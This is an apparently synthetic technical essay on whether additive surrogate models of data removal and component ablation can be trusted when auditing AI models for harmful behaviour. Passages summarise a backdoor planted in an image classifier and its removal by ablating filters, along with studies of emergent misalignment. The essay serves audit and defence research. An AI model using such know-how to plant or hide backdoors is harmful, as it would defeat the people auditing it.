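# When additive surrogate models of interventions can be trusted for safety audits

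## Additive surrogates and the questions an audit puts to them

An additive surrogate is a simple model that predicts how a more complicated system will behave when some of its parts are removed. It gives each part one fixed score and adds up the scores of the parts that remain. In machine learning, the system is usually a training set, whose parts are examples or whole data sources, or a trained neural network, whose parts are neurons, filters or attention heads (the components of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another). Researchers have used these scores to find test images that had leaked into the training data and the few training images on which a particular prediction depends. An auditor would use them to identify which data or components caused a model to behave harmfully, a purpose that tolerates less error.

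Outside audits of AI developers are about to become more common. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers, meaning companies that train the largest models and take in more than $500 million a year, to retain an independent auditor annually. In December 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The Illinois audit covers compliance and internal controls. The clause that creates it doesn't specify a method for attributing a behavior to data or components, and requires the auditor only to describe the audit's methodology. The White House accord behind the companies' pledge calls for an outside auditor to assess whether their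 controls work, and Mascellino's summary of it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) doesn't mention an attribution method either. Auditors who do attribute a behavior will have to choose a method and justify their choice.

### Units, interventions and outcomes

The units are the parts that an auditor removes or keeps. A unit can be as small as one neuron or one training example, or as large as a data source with millions of documents. The auditor removes a data source by retraining the model without it, and removes an attention head by overwriting its output, for instance with zeros, while the trained model runs. Researchers call the second method ablation. Both methods are interventions because the auditor changes the system and measures the effect. This gives better evidence of a cause than noticing that a harmful answer resembles a document in the training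 data.

N is the full set of units, and S is the subset present. The outcome function v(S) is the behavior measured when only the units in S are present. In an audit, it might be the share of test prompts to which the model responds with dangerous instructions. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) applied this setup to training data. They fixed a learning algorithm and a test image, trained networks on many subsets of the training images, and recorded how much each network favored the correct label. Because training involves chance, the same subset gives somewhat different results from run to run, so v(S) is best read as an average over runs.

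A set of d units has 2^d subsets. Four units give 16, few enough to list by hand, but 24 give almost 17 million. An auditor can measure v on only a small share of these and needs a surrogate, a function that takes less compute to evaluate, to estimate v on the rest.

### One score per unit

The additive surrogate is

v̂(S) = b + Σ aᵢ, summing over the units i in S.

The constant b is the predicted outcome with no units present, and aᵢ is the score of unit i. The scores can come from regression on the outcomes of random subsets, averages of a unit's effect over many contexts (Shapley and Banzhaf values), or estimates from the model's gradients (influence functions). With any of these methods, once the scores are summed, adding unit i to a set that lacks it changes the prediction by aᵢ, whatever else the set contains. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for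 Training Data Attribution*, prove this for any fixed list of scores, however it was calculated. The restriction comes from reusing one list for every subset. An auditor who recomputed the scores after each removal could get effects that vary with context, but this would take more computation.

Additivity is a strong assumption about how a neural network trains, but it keeps the surrogate small and sometimes works very well. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so an additive surrogate for it has 50,001 parameters. A term for every pair of images would add about 1.25 billion more. On new random subsets of the training images, Ilyas and colleagues' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of the networks. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, they could also identify fewer than 200 training images whose removal led networks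 to misclassify the test image. Additivity can therefore be a good approximation even when the underlying process is complicated, but it is difficult for an auditor to tell when it is.

### Interaction, redundancy and complementarity

What the additive form leaves out is easiest to see next to the complete form. Let zᵢ be 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is absent. Every outcome function, as Heidari and colleagues show, has exactly one expansion of the form

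v(S) = c₀ + Σ cᵢzᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

where the second sum runs over pairs of units, the third over triples, and so on up to a single term that contains every unit. An additive surrogate has room for the constant and the first sum only. (Its scores need not equal the cᵢ, because a fitting method may push part of the missing terms into them.)

An interaction is a dependence of one unit's effect on which other units are present, and in the expansion it takes the form of a nonzero coefficient on a term with two or more units. For two units the coefficient is

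c₁₂ = v(both) − v(1 only) − v(2 only) + v(neither),

which is the effect of adding unit 1 when unit 2 is present, minus its effect when unit 2 is absent. Redundancy is the interaction in which either of two units is enough, so that removing one alone changes little. Complementarity is the interaction in which the units have their effect only together. With the outcome at 1 when the behavior occurs in full and 0 when it does not occur, the pure cases look like this:

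| Units present | No interaction | Redundancy | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient c₁₂ | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Removing both units ends the behavior in every column. Removing only one eliminates half of the behavior when the units don't interact, none of it under redundancy, and all of it under complementarity. An auditor who removed each unit separately and added the two effects would estimate joint effects of 1, 0, and 2, respectively, although the actual joint effect is 1 in every case.

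### Four data sources

Suppose that a developer trains a model on four data sources. A and B each contain the first half of a dangerous procedure, and C and D each contain the second half. The model gives out the procedure exactly when its training data include A or B and also C or D. The function comes from Heidari and colleagues, who published it in October 2026 as a description of a question that a model answers correctly only if it has trained on at least one data group from each of two pairs. Putting a harmful behavior in place of the correct answer leaves the arithmetic as it was. These are the outcomes for all 16 subsets:

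| | Neither C nor D | C only | D only | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom right corner, all four sources are present, and removing any one of them leaves the outcome at 1. The leave-one-out effect, which is the change in outcome when one unit is removed and all others stay, is therefore zero for each source. Removing A and B together drops the outcome to 0, as does removing C and D together. Removing A and C together changes nothing, because B and D are still there.

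If the auditor uses the four leave-one-out effects as scores, the surrogate predicts that the behavior will survive any removal, even the removal of all the data. No other scores predict every removal correctly either. Removing A and B ends the behavior, so their scores would have to add up to 1. The same is true of C and D, so the four scores would have to total 2. But removing A and C changes nothing, and neither does removing B and D, so each of those pairs would have to add up to 0, and the four scores would also have to total 0. Because these totals differ by 2, the sizes of the errors on the four predictions must add up to at least 2. Every additive surrogate therefore misjudges at least one of these removals by half of the full effect or more.

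The complete expansion has nine terms. With each letter standing for 1 if the source is present and 0 if it is absent,

v = AC + AD + BC + BD − ABC − ABD − ACD − BCD + ABCD.

No source has a term of its own, and there is no AB term. A and B are redundant, but they have no effect, alone or together, when C and D are both absent, so their redundancy first appears in the term −ABC. Pairwise tests can miss it for the same reason. With C present and D absent, A and B reproduce the redundancy column of the two-unit table. A and C reproduce the complementarity column when B and D are absent but show no interaction when B and D are present, so a test for interactions in one context is weak evidence about interactions in another.

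Real training runs can also produce something close to this function, at least when researchers design for it. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on subsets of 24 data groups. The network had to combine several relations to answer a question, and two of these relations each had three interchangeable groups that supplied examples. The researchers then removed all the groups supplying one relation and compared the change in the log-probability of the right answer with the changes various surrogates had predicted. The linear surrogate, fitted to 1,024 subsets, had a typical error of 2.74, equivalent to misjudging a probability by a factor of about fifteen. The best surrogate with interaction terms had an error of 1.40, a factor of about four. The task was meant to contain strong interactions, so these results are weak evidence of how often auditors will find such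 interactions in ordinary data.

### Four audit questions

An auditor may want to know which units matter most to a behavior, how much the behavior changes if the developer removes a given group of units, whether the remaining units play no part in it, or which unit is responsible for it. The same list of scores can be good enough to answer one of these questions and useless for another, even though the questions sound alike.

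Ranking requires the least of a surrogate, because only the order of the scores has to be right for an auditor with ten thousand data sources to decide where to look first. In the four-source example, a surrogate with four equal scores correctly ranks the interchangeable sources but mispredicts the effects of removing them. Heidari and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a 12-group task, where surrogates that differed in how well they recovered the interactions were about equally good at picking out a useful subset. Rankings can also fail. If the example had a fifth source E, full of cooking recipes and with no bearing on the behavior, its leave-one-out effect would be zero, the same as that of A, B, C and D, so a ranking by those effects does not separate the recipes from the dangerous material.

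Suppose instead that the developer proposes to delete everything from one supplier, and the auditor has to predict how far the behavior will fall. The size of the predicted drop now matters, and it has to be right for one particular subset, which may be quite unlike the random subsets used to compute the scores. If the scores are leave-one-out effects, their sum can be wrong only because of terms in the expansion that contain at least two deleted units, since each unit's own effect already includes its interactions with the units that stay. This is why the zeros for A and C happen to add up to the right answer, because the terms that contain both cancel, while the zeros for A and B do not.

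Clearing the remaining units takes much more. A unit is innocent if adding it to any set of other units leaves v unchanged. If v were additive, a score of zero would establish this. Here all four sources have a leave-one-out effect of zero, but none is innocent. Adding A, for example, switches the behavior on in three of the eight possible combinations of B, C and D. A successful repair doesn't clear the remaining sources either. If the developer deletes A and B and trains again, the behavior disappears, but C and D still hold half of the procedure. If next year's training data include a new source that repeats what was in A, the behavior will return, and C and D will contribute to it as much as they did the first time.

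Responsibility is a different sort of question because even the complete truth table does not settle it. Lawyers often begin with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without a given party's contribution. If four vendors supplied the four sources, the harm would still have occurred without any one of them. If the outcome function were additive, the obvious division would be to hold each vendor responsible for its own score. With interactions, somebody has to choose a rule for dividing a joint effect, and that choice is partly a judgment about fairness. Responsibility also depends on where the auditor draws the boundaries between units. Suppose one company owns both A and B, and the auditor treats its data as a single unit. The model, the data and the behavior are unchanged, but the harm would not have occurred without this company's data, though it would still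 have occurred without C or without D.

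## Choosing the outcome, the units and the intervention

Before computing any scores, an auditor has to choose how to measure the behavior, where to draw the boundaries between units, and what removing a unit means. These choices define the outcome function v(S), so they affect how well a sum can approximate it. The same model and training data can look additive under some choices and show many interactions under others.

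### The outcome scale

A language model's raw output is a list of numbers called logits, one for each possible next token, and a final step converts them into probabilities. Suppose a model can only comply with a dangerous request or refuse it. Its probability of complying is then 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where the margin x is the logit for complying minus the logit for refusing. Suppose also that two units each add 3 to the margin. The table shows two baselines, where the baseline is the margin with neither unit present. The last column gives the coefficient c₁₂ defined earlier.

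| Outcome | Neither | One | Both | Prediction for both from summing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, baseline −4 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.52 | +0.36 |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −1.31 | −0.13 | 1.39 | −1.52 |
| Margin, baseline 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 1.41 | −0.41 |
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −0.05 | −0.002 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

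The units do not interact on the margin scale. In probability, they look complementary from the lower baseline and redundant from the higher one, where adding their separate effects gives an impossible probability of 1.41. They look redundant from both baselines in log-probability, which is the usual training loss with its sign reversed. Leave-one-out effects can also mislead, since removing either unit alone from the higher baseline lowers the probability by less than 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.50.

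Yes-or-no outcomes exaggerate this. Suppose the auditor records only whether complying is the more likely answer. With a baseline of −4, the outcome is 0 for neither unit, 0 for one and 1 for both, which is pure complementarity. With a baseline of −2, the outcomes are 0, 1 and 1, which is pure redundancy.

Changing the scale doesn't get rid of every interaction. In the four-source example, removing A or B alone has no effect, but removing both has a large one. An effect of zero is zero on any scale, so no rescaling can make the individual effects add up to the joint effect. An auditor who finds an interaction in probabilities should check whether it also appears in the margin before concluding that one unit backs up another.

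The effects of model components should add up better in logits than in probabilities, because the components of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, add their outputs to a shared running total, and the logits are roughly a linear function of that total. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) report that most effects of replacing activations are additive in logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the baseline. The scale can also change which parts look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced activations in GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of a sentence's subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 in probability but only 1.22 in logit difference.

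Training data has no running total of this kind, so researchers have looked for outcomes that a linear model happens to fit. Ilyas and colleagues used the margin between the correct label and the strongest wrong one. Correctness was a poor alternative because the networks were all right or all wrong on more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, leaving no variation for a regression to explain. They also trained 200 networks on one fixed subset and tested whether the run-to-run noise was normally distributed, which would suit least-squares regression. The margin passed this test, while correctness, probability and loss failed it for almost every image. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) chose the similar log(p/(1 − p)) and warned that any additive attribution is limited in how well it can predict an outcome that isn't close to linear in the training examples.

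Loss is still a common choice. *MAGIC* (2025), which presents another data attribution method, defines the outcome as the loss on a test example. Loss is easy to compute, but it flattens out once the model is confident of an answer, so an auditor who uses it should expect apparent redundancy like that in the table.

The outcome that an additive surrogate fits well may differ from the one an audit is about. Regulators and the public care how often a model gives harmful answers, and auditors usually measure this with a second model acting as a judge. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, a study of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model give harmful answers on other topics. They collected ten answers to each of 44 prompts, had a judge score each answer from 0 to 9, and counted scores below 3 as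 misaligned. Moving the cutoff slightly or using the average score gave qualitatively the same results, which is reassuring because a cutoff can create interactions. The rate is also noisy: with 440 independent answers, a rate of 45% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and the largest reduction they got by deleting a fifth of the data was about 5 points. They trained twelve models per condition, which averages out much of the noise.

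A reasonable compromise is to fit the surrogate to margins, convert its prediction for each prompt into a probability, and compare the average with the measured rate of harmful answers. This works best when a short, fixed answer separates compliance from refusal. Longer answers require a target built from the model's real responses. The auditor should also record the two logits that make up the margin separately, because Heimersheim and Nanda caution that an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can shift the margin just by making the favored answer less likely.

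### Units and groups

An auditor can also choose units between single training examples and whole data sources, such as documents or clusters of near-duplicates. Units inside a model can also be learned features, which are patterns of activity that researchers extract with a separate training procedure. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024), which introduced the component attribution method COAR, divided one image classifier into 22,720 filters and another into 82,944 rows of weights. Smaller units give a more detailed answer, but the auditor has more scores to estimate and is more likely to split one function among several units.

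Duplicates show most clearly how the choice of unit affects the result. If a training set contains 50 copies of a dangerous document and any one of them is enough to produce the full effect, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. If the auditor treats all 50 as one unit, that unit gets the full effect and the surrogate no longer has to model the redundancy. However, the score then describes only the group. It can't be used to predict what happens if the developer deletes 30 copies, or to identify which supplier's copy the model learned from. It also depends on finding every copy. If the duplicate detector misses a paraphrase, deleting the cluster may change nothing, and the cluster will look harmless.

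Grouping can also create a redundancy. In the four-source example, an auditor who combines A with B and C with D gets two complementary units, and removing either one ends the behavior. Combining A with C and B with D gives two redundant units, because each pair contains the whole procedure. Each unit's leave-one-out effect is 1 under the first grouping and 0 under the second. Putting all four sources into one unit makes the surrogate perfectly additive but nearly useless. Additivity alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a grouping. Better reasons are ones the auditor can state before measuring anything, such as similar text, a common supplier, or a deletion the developer is considering.

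The same applies inside a model, although similar components are harder to recognize than similar documents. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) describes three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model name the right person in a sentence. Ablating all three lowers the margin in favor of the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. An auditor could treat all eleven heads as one unit and measure their joint effect, but someone would have to identify the backups first.

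### Removing data

Deleting a data source also changes how the model trains on the remaining data. If the number of passes over the data is fixed, the model trains for fewer steps. If the number of steps is fixed, it trains on each remaining document more often. Either choice can be sensible, but they are different interventions and can give different results.

In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, deleting the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%, and deleting the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Repeating some of the remaining data to restore the number of steps made little difference to these results. It made a large difference when they kept only the top 1%. One pass over those 59 examples caused little misalignment, while repeating them for as many steps as the full run produced most of the full run's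 misalignment. With 16 examples per step, a single pass is only about four steps, fewer than the ten over which the learning rate rose to its maximum. The single pass was therefore a weak test of whether those examples were enough to cause misalignment.

Keeping the number of steps fixed can also create an interaction. Suppose the rate of harmful answers equals the share of harmful documents in the training data, and two sources contribute 50 harmful documents each to a set with 100 harmless ones. The rate starts at 0.50. Deleting one source lowers it to 0.33 and deleting both lowers it to 0, so the single effects sum to 0.33 while the joint effect is 0.50. If the auditor instead replaces each deleted document with a harmless one, the rate goes from 0.50 to 0.25 to 0, and the effects are additive.

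Replacement data may have effects of its own. Ilyas and colleagues deleted up to 200 training images to make networks misclassify a test image, but changing the labels of 35 was enough. Swapping bad advice for good advice could similarly train the model against the behavior, and the auditor would then overstate how much the bad advice had contributed. Text on an unrelated subject is a safer replacement, though the auditor should still test it.

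### Ablating components

Ablation tests the particular model that the developer has deployed, while retraining tests what a training recipe tends to produce. Ablation also takes much less compute. The auditor has to choose what replaces a component's normal output, and this choice can affect the result.

Zero ablation is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference prompts. If a head pushes the model toward compliance by the same amount on every reference prompt, mean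 ablation leaves that push in place and the head appears to have no effect.

The replacement value can reverse the apparent interaction between two heads. Suppose a harmful answer appears when their combined output exceeds 1.3, and each head outputs 1 on the prompt but averages 0.6 over the reference prompts. Zeroing either head lowers the total from 2 to 1 and stops the answer, so the heads look complementary. Replacing one head's output with its mean lowers the total only to 1.6, and the answer still appears. Replacing both lowers the total to 1.2 and stops the answer, so the heads look redundant.

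Shah and colleagues caution that ablation overwrites a component rather than removing it from the network. Overwriting it gives the later layers inputs unlike those they received in training. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the component's contribution with the network's response to unusual inputs, and the scores predict this combined effect. They don't predict how the model would have behaved if trained without the component, since other parts might then have learned to do the same job.

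Before producing logits, a transformer rescales its running total to a standard size, a step that people often ignore. If an ablation shrinks the total, the rescaling amplifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for a head in a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution to the right answer was largest. The amplification occurred on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it. Effects on logits are therefore only approximately additive, and zero ablation may make the approximation worse.

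Resample ablation keeps activations closer to normal but adds noise. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the results varied substantially between replacements, so a single draw isn't enough. Some results hold up across methods. When Shah and colleagues halved activations in an image classifier instead of zeroing them, the resulting scores still predicted the effects of zeroing. That is good evidence for the classifier, but an auditor of a language model would need to repeat the comparison.

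The direction of the intervention also matters. An auditor can overwrite a component in a run that produces the harmful answer, or copy its activation from that run into one that doesn't. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, overwriting one head at a time identifies neither, while copying one at a time identifies both, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple circuit. If the model needs both heads, overwriting identifies both and copying identifies neither.

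### What to fix in writing

Four outcomes, three groupings and three interventions already make 36 possible analyses. An auditor who sees all the results before choosing one can probably find an analysis that clears a particular supplier, even without acting in bad faith. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of language model components and found that each used a different combination of ablation choices. They also found that small changes in method could substantially alter how well a proposed explanation scored.

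An auditor should therefore write down the main analysis before seeing any scores, along with the alternatives that the report will include whatever they show. For the four-source model, the plan might specify:

- the test prompts, the judge model and its cutoff, with the rate of harmful answers as the main outcome and the margin as a second one;
- A, B, C and D as the units, and the similarity threshold for grouping duplicates that appear in more than one source;
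- deletion followed by retraining for a fixed number of steps, the number of runs per subset, and a second set of runs with unrelated text in place of the deleted data;
- for any ablations, the replacement value, the reference prompts, the token positions and the direction of the test;
- how far a predicted group effect may be from the measured one before the auditor stops relying on sums.

The auditor can still use a pilot to choose the outcome scale. For example, Ilyas and colleagues' noise check requires repeated training on one subset but no attribution scores. If a later problem forces a change to the plan, the auditor should record the date of the change and the reason for it, and report the results under both versions.

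## Fitting a linear model to sampled interventions

Once the outcome, units and intervention are settled, an auditor can remove many units at once, at random, and use regression to estimate how much each one contributed. In the four-source example, removing one unit at a time shows no change in the outcome. The regression produces a linear datamodel when the units are training data and a component attribution when they are parts of a trained model. The steps are nearly the same, but each measurement takes a full training run for a datamodel and only a forward pass (one run of the finished model on an input) for a component attribution.

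### Linear datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced the method, built a datamodel for one test image as follows:

1. Draw a random subset that contains a fixed share of the training images, such as half.
2. Train a network from scratch on the subset and record its margin on the test image.
3. Write down the inclusion vector, a list with a 1 for each training image in the subset and a 0 for each image left out.
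4. Repeat this for many subsets, and set some of the results aside for tuning and testing.
5. Regress the margins on the inclusion vectors. The coefficients are the scores.

The regression chooses the constant b and the scores aᵢ that minimize

(1/m) Σⱼ (v(Sⱼ) − b − Σᵢ aᵢzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|,

where m is the number of subsets and zᵢⱼ is 1 if subset j contains unit i. The first part is the average squared error. The second part is a penalty on the size of the scores, and a regression with this penalty is known as the lasso. It sets many scores to exactly zero, which suits the expectation that a prediction depends on only a few of the 50,000 training images. The penalty matters a great deal at this scale. Without it, a regression on 300,000 trained networks predicted the outcomes of new subsets less accurately than a regression on 10,000 networks with a well-chosen λ, because it had fitted the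 noise.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data and 1.5 million on random tenths. This was feasible because the networks were small. Training one on half the data took 17 seconds on a single GPU, so the 300,000 needed about 1,400 GPU-hours. The researchers also reused the same networks for every test image. An auditor can likewise measure a hundred behaviors on one pool of trained models and run a regression for each, since the regressions take little compute compared with training.

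The correlation above 0.99 was for subsets of the same size as those used for fitting. Auditors will usually care about a different test, in which the researchers deleted 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, chosen because they resembled the test image or had extreme scores. The sum of the deleted images' scores had a correlation with the actual change after retraining of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite photographs. This is encouraging because the deleted groups were far from random and the remaining training sets were far larger than the subsets used for fitting. But even the largest group was only 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were too large or too small by the same factor.

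### What a score measures

If the outcome function isn't additive, the regression is fitting a model of the wrong form, and it may be unclear what its coefficients mean. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, answer this exactly. Suppose that each unit enters a subset independently with probability p, that the auditor has as many subsets as needed, and that there is no penalty. Then each score is

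aᵢ = the average of v(S with i) − v(S without i),

taken over subsets S of the other units drawn at the same rate p. The average squared error that remains is the total weight of all the interactions.

The result for the scores follows from including each unit independently of the others. The subsets with A and the subsets without A then contain the same mix of other units on average, so any difference between their average outcomes must come from A. Under the same independence condition, a regression on all the units at once makes this comparison for each of them.

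Rewriting the full expansion of v with zᵢ − p in place of each zᵢ shows why the interactions end up in the error. The pair of units 1 and 2, for example, contributes a multiple of (z₁ − p)(z₂ − p). This product averages to zero whether or not unit 1 is present, because z₂ − p averages to zero in both cases. The pair term is therefore uncorrelated with the presence of either unit, so no set of scores can capture any of it. The same is true of terms with three or more units. The terms are also uncorrelated with one another, so the variance of v is the sum of the variances they contribute, which are their weights. R-squared, the share of the variance in outcomes that the surrogate explains, is one minus the ratio of the interactions' total weight to the variance of v.

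Rewriting the expansion changes its coefficients by moving part of each interaction into the scores of the single units, and the amount moved depends on the inclusion rate p. Two auditors who study the same model at different rates can therefore get different scores without either making a mistake. If v is additive, the scores are the same at every rate.

### The four sources at two rates

At p = 0.5, all 16 subsets of A, B, C and D are equally likely. Adding A switches the behavior on in three of the eight combinations of the other sources, so its score is 3/8. The other three sources have the same score by symmetry, and the model's constant term is −3/16. The variance of the outcome is 63/256, of which the four scores explain 36/256, giving an R-squared of 4/7. The remaining 27/256 consists of 18/256 from the redundancy of A with B and of C with D, 4/256 from the four pairs that combine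 the two halves of the procedure, and 5/256 from interactions among three or four sources.

A makes a difference only when B is absent and C or D is present. At p = 0.9, these conditions have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.99, so A's score is their product, 0.099. The table compares the two fits.

| | Actual | Fit at p = 0.5 | Fit at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each source | | 0.375 | 0.099 |
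| Constant | | −0.19 | 0.62 |
| R-squared | | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Outcome with all four sources | 1 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Without A | 1 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Without A and C | 1 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Without A and B | 0 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| With no sources | 0 | −0.19 | 0.62 |

Both fits make the same prediction for removing A and C as for removing A and B. The fit at p = 0.9 also predicts that most of the behavior would remain if all the data were deleted. But its typical error is smaller than the other fit's, 0.13 against 0.32 on subsets drawn at the rate used for fitting. The behavior occurs in 98% of the subsets drawn at p = 0.9, so a surrogate that always predicts something close to 1 is seldom far off. Its few large errors are on the removals that end the behavior, which are the ones an auditor most needs to predict.

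The penalty can make this worse. In the theorem's setting, it moves every score toward zero by λ/(2p(1 − p)) and sets any score smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.02, the scores at p = 0.5 fall from 0.375 to 0.335. At p = 0.9 the shift is 0.11, so all four sources receive a score of zero. An auditor who took a zero as evidence that a source was not responsible would clear the entire training set.

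How the auditor draws subsets also matters when there are few units. Ilyas and colleagues kept a fixed number of images each time, which is practically the same as including each image independently when there are 50,000. But suppose an auditor always keeps exactly two of the four sources. The behavior then occurs in two of the three subsets that contain A (with C or with D) and in two of the three that don't (B with C or with D). The comparison shows no effect for A or any other source, and a penalized regression sets all four coefficients to zero. With only a handful of sources, the auditor should decide independently whether to include each one or, better, measure every subset.

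### Sampling at one rate and removing at another

A developer who proposes to delete a supplier's data starts from the full training set, but the score of 3/8 is a source's average effect when about half of the others are missing. The average is correct, but it overstates the effect of deleting A alone and understates the effect of deleting A and B together. Raising p brings the subsets closer to the full training set. However, as p approaches 1, the scores approach the leave-one-out effects, which are all zero here.

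Ilyas and colleagues describe the choice of subset size as a choice between large and small groups of training examples. Suppose a photograph of a plane against a blue sky has many similar photographs in the training set. If each subset keeps most of the data, some of those photographs are always present, so the networks always do well on the plane and the regression gives each of them little weight. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out the whole group, and the regression then divides the group's effect among its members. For one CIFAR-10 test image, a datamodel fitted to subsets of 10% of the data gave its highest scores to a set of near-duplicates that a datamodel fitted to 50% subsets had missed. Small subsets are a poor choice for an unusual image that depends on two or three examples, because they rarely include those examples and much else varies at the same time.

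An auditor therefore has a reason to use a low rate when a dangerous document may have many copies and a high rate when a few rare documents may be responsible. If the auditor doesn't know which is the case, fitting at two rates is sensible. Scores that differ between the rates by more than their sampling error are a sign of interactions, though scores that agree don't rule them out. The audit should state the rate alongside every score, because "source A contributes 0.375" has no definite meaning without it. Another disadvantage of a low rate is that a language model trained on half of its data may be too weak to show the behavior, whichever sources it trained on.

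The gap between a group's effect and the sum of its scores can be much larger than in the four-source example. Saunshi and colleagues consider a prediction that is right only if more than half of a set of related training examples are present. When p is above 0.5, nearly every sample contains more of these examples than the prediction needs, so removing one rarely matters, but removing a large group can change the outcome. They prove that the group's average effect can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group. If the probability of a correct answer instead rises gradually with the number of related examples, the discrepancy disappears on a log-odds scale. This is another reason to fit to margins, though it relies on the examples' effects being additive inside the model.

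### Ablating components at random

COAR, the component attribution method of Shah and colleagues, applies the same regression to a finished model. The researchers zeroed a random share of a network's components, recorded the margin on a given image, and repeated this tens of thousands of times. They then fitted the scores by ordinary least squares, without the penalty. These were the settings for three image classifiers:

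| Model and dataset | Components | Share ablated each time | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 |

On new random ablations of 5% of the ResNet-50's filters, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured margins. Leave-one-out scores, the best of the four alternatives tested, had a correlation of 0.34. The theorem helps explain the gap. A leave-one-out score measures a filter's effect while every other filter works normally, but the test ablated more than 1,100 filters at once. COAR's scores are averages over ablations of this kind, so the test favors them. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of ablated filters rose from the 10% used for fitting to 15%.

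A correlation of 0.74 also leaves about 45% of the variance in a typical image's margin unexplained, since its square is 0.55. Retraining noise can't account for this, because the network is fixed and the same ablation always gives the same margin. Estimation error should be small too, because there are more than 20 ablations for each score. Most of the unexplained variance therefore probably comes from interactions among filters.

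The low ablation rate makes the linear model underestimate the joint effect of components that can substitute for each other. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce a harmful answer, and the auditor ablates 5% of the heads at a time. Both heads are missing in only one run out of 400. Each gets a score equal to 5% of their joint effect, so the sum of their scores predicts only a tenth of the effect of ablating both. Sampling at p = 0.5 would reveal more of the redundancy, but a network with half of its components zeroed is unlikely to produce a coherent answer.

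Scores can still guide a successful intervention when their sums are inaccurate. Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 with a backdoor, a planted pattern that lets an attacker control the model's predictions. Half of the airplane training images contained a small blue square, and adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. They computed COAR scores for ten images, each with and without the square, and ranked the filters by how much their scores differed between the two versions. Ablating 25 filters, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on other images by no more than one percentage point.

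This is strong evidence that the 25 filters account for most of the backdoor's effect, because the researchers ablated them together and measured the result. The scores only had to rank useful filters near the top. However, the researchers knew what the trigger looked like, so they could make matched pairs. An auditor who only suspects a backdoor would have to find the trigger first.

### Language models

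Shah and colleagues also applied COAR to two language models. They divided GPT-2 into 64,512 rows of weights and ran 200,000 ablations on short children's stories, and the average correlation was 0.85. They divided Phi-2, a larger model, into 55,552 blocks of weights and ran 100,000 ablations on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the correlation was 0.66. Phi-2 had fewer than two ablations per score, so its lower correlation may reflect noisy estimates as much as interactions.

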